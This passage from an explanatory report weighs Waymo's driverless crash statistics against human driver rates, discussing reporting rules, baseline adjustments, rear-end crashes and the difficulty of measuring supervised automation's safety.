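Counting every scrape would make Waymo's crash rate 83% higher than that of human drivers instead of 68% lower. The 2015 figure of 9.1 is therefore not evidence that driverless cars are dangerous, and the drop from 9.1 to 1.28 does not measure how much they have improved.

Changes in reporting rules can also be mistaken for changes in driving. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most minor damage, so reported crashes per mile should have fallen from then on, even if the cars drove exactly as before.

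### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles, more than five times as many as in the IIHS study. It concentrates on crashes that are less likely to go unreported, so Waymo does not have to judge which minor ones people would report.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
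| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |

These counts are approximate because they are calculated from the published percentages and differences. Waymo (2026) also reported reductions in injury crashes of 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate, but far too few to support a conclusion. By June 2026 the cars had driven enough miles for a clearer comparison, with nine crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected.

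Austin no longer looks like an exception either. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there, with 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The IIHS study counted crashes of all severities, so the measures differ, but the June 2026 figure is based on almost 40 times as many miles.

Waymo says the airbags in its cars inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself were 95% rarer than expected, so the lower injury rate cannot be due mainly to the absence of passengers.

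The expected numbers depend on how Waymo calculates the human rate. For San Francisco, Waymo puts that rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the institute's rate, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. One reason for the gap is that Waymo adds about 47% to the police figures to allow for unreported injuries. The same correction raises the institute's rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles to 1.96 and 2.54, close to Waymo's 1.95 and 2.49, but it raises the San Francisco rate to only 1.87.

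Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location. Waymo adjusts the human rate to reflect the districts where its cars drive most, instead of using the whole urban area. This is reasonable in principle. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that Waymo's early test areas in San Francisco were safer than the county average, while its later taxi service concentrated on areas where the expected crash rate was over 30% higher than that average. But the adjustment changes the result a lot. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco when compared with a human rate of 6.71, and 64% fewer when compared with a rate of 1.87.

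In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, the driverless cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. These were liability claims, in which somebody else seeks compensation, so they mostly leave out crashes where another driver was to blame. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before insurers price automated miles differently.

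### Do other drivers run into automated cars?

Simulations gave some reason to expect that automated cars would be hit from behind more often. One of the UN's model drivers often braked earlier than people did, and Autoware stopped at a green light. Either could surprise the driver behind. Early on, one person quoted by Government Technology advised against driving behind a self-driving car because "it might be overly cautious and stop".

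Eight of the 11 crashes in Schoettle and Sivak's analysis of early crash reports were rear-end collisions, which seemed to confirm the fear. But a high proportion of rear-end collisions does not mean a high rate of them, because if a car almost never causes a crash, other people will cause most of the crashes it has.

In the IIHS study, being hit from behind by one other vehicle accounted for 20% of Waymo's reportable crashes, compared with 11% for human drivers. But Waymo's cars were hit this way 13 times, and at the human rate per mile they would have been hit about 22 times over the same distance. This is the 40% reduction in the table above. The confidence interval runs from a 65% reduction to a 3% increase, so the study does not quite establish that Waymo's cars are hit from behind less often than human drivers' cars, but it provides no evidence that they are hit more often.

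Waymo's larger data set suggests that the advantage may be small. Its cars had 88 rear-end crashes that injured someone, compared with 169 expected for human drivers over the same distance. This 48% reduction is the smallest for any type of injury crash that Waymo lists. The figure covers both running into other cars and being hit by them. In the IIHS study, the Waymo was the car in front in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. If the same proportion holds here, other drivers ran into Waymo's cars about 76 times, compared with about 85 times expected for human drivers.

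Even if automated and human-driven cars were hit from behind equally often, that would not prove that people have no trouble following automated cars. Human drivers sometimes brake late and hard, which contributes to their being hit, and Waymo's cars may do this less often. The crashes avoided this way could offset some extra ones caused by unexpected stops. Scanlon and colleagues mention an analysis of 57 million miles in which Waymo's cars were hit from behind in notably different ways from human-driven cars.

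Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a Waymo stops suddenly and the driver behind swerves into the next lane and hits someone else, the comparison does not count that collision. The police data on human drivers have the same gap, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't measure this kind of harm. Researchers would need to study the traffic around automated cars, as well as the cars' own crashes, to find out how often it happens.

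### What the records can test

A crash rate per mile depends on how often conflicts arise and how often they end in a collision. Waymo's record shows that its cars do well on the two combined, but not how much each contributes.

The simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler are hard to check against the crash record because the two make different comparisons. In the simulations, Waymo's software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, close to the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes on real roads. But the simulations covered only conflicts in which the human driver had crashed, while the road figure compares Waymo's cars with average drivers in ordinary driving.

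The more demanding prediction from Chandler, that the software does slightly better than a driver who always pays attention, cannot be tested with crash records because that would require the crash rate of attentive, sober drivers. Police can record that a driver was drunk or distracted, but nobody measures how many miles people drive drunk or distracted, or how many they drive sober and attentive.

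Other software has no crash record to compare with the simulation. Liu and colleagues estimated that Autoware would have about 3,000 crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars had 7.4 per million miles, even counting every scrape. Waymo uses a different program, so its lower rate doesn't show that the Autoware estimate is wrong. Testing that estimate would take a record of Autoware's own miles and crashes.

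The take-over experiments provide no basis for predictions about driverless taxis, because nobody inside has to take over. Waymo's cars can request information from a remote worker when a situation is unclear, but the company says the software keeps driving.

### Crashes with supervised automation

Waymo's record also does not measure the safety of cars that need a driver to supervise them. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 25 of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes happened while a person was supervising the automation. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for supervised driving because Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation.

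NHTSA's reporting rules also cover Level 2 systems in private cars, but here too they do not require manufacturers to report how far people drive with the automation switched on. A high number of reported crashes could therefore mean that a manufacturer's system is dangerous or just that many people use it.

Even with mileage data, crash rates for cars with supervised automation would be hard to compare with the average. People often use these systems on motorways, while the average includes city streets. The cars are also newer than average and usually have other safety equipment. In the Swiss Re study, property-damage claims for Waymo's cars were 88% below the average for all human-driven cars and 86% below that for recent models, which implies that recent models had about 14% fewer such claims than human-driven cars overall. Automatic emergency braking, which works while a person is driving,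 roughly halves the number of times a car runs into the one ahead, according to Waymo. An insurer that compared cars with supervised automation to all other cars could mistake the benefits of newer cars and other safety equipment for an effect of the automation.

The 2015 test cars had both a supervisor and a known mileage, but they are a poor guide to ordinary owners because their operators were employees whose job was to watch the car. In two of the 11 crashes, the operator was trying to take back control, and Schoettle and Sivak saw no sign that leaving the automation on would have changed the outcome. The reports also don't show how many crashes the operators prevented. Researchers have to estimate that by simulating what the car would have done if nobody had stepped in.

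The safety margins measured in earlier experiments do not predict whether supervised automation causes more crashes or fewer, because the same car could increase them in one situation and reduce them in another. At Leeds, drivers spent about a quarter less time closing in on the vehicle ahead when the car controlled the gap. On the German test track, drivers using Autopilot came much closer to an obstacle that the system could not avoid.

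Invented numbers can show how the number of conflicts and the share that end in a crash might combine. Suppose manual drivers meet 100 conflicts per million miles and crash in 2% of them, or two crashes. If automation reduces conflicts to 75 but drivers then crash in 3% of them, there will be 2.25 crashes. If they crash in 2.5%, there will be about 1.9. A small change in how well people supervise could therefore determine whether the system increases or reduces crashes, even if it always keeps a longer gap.
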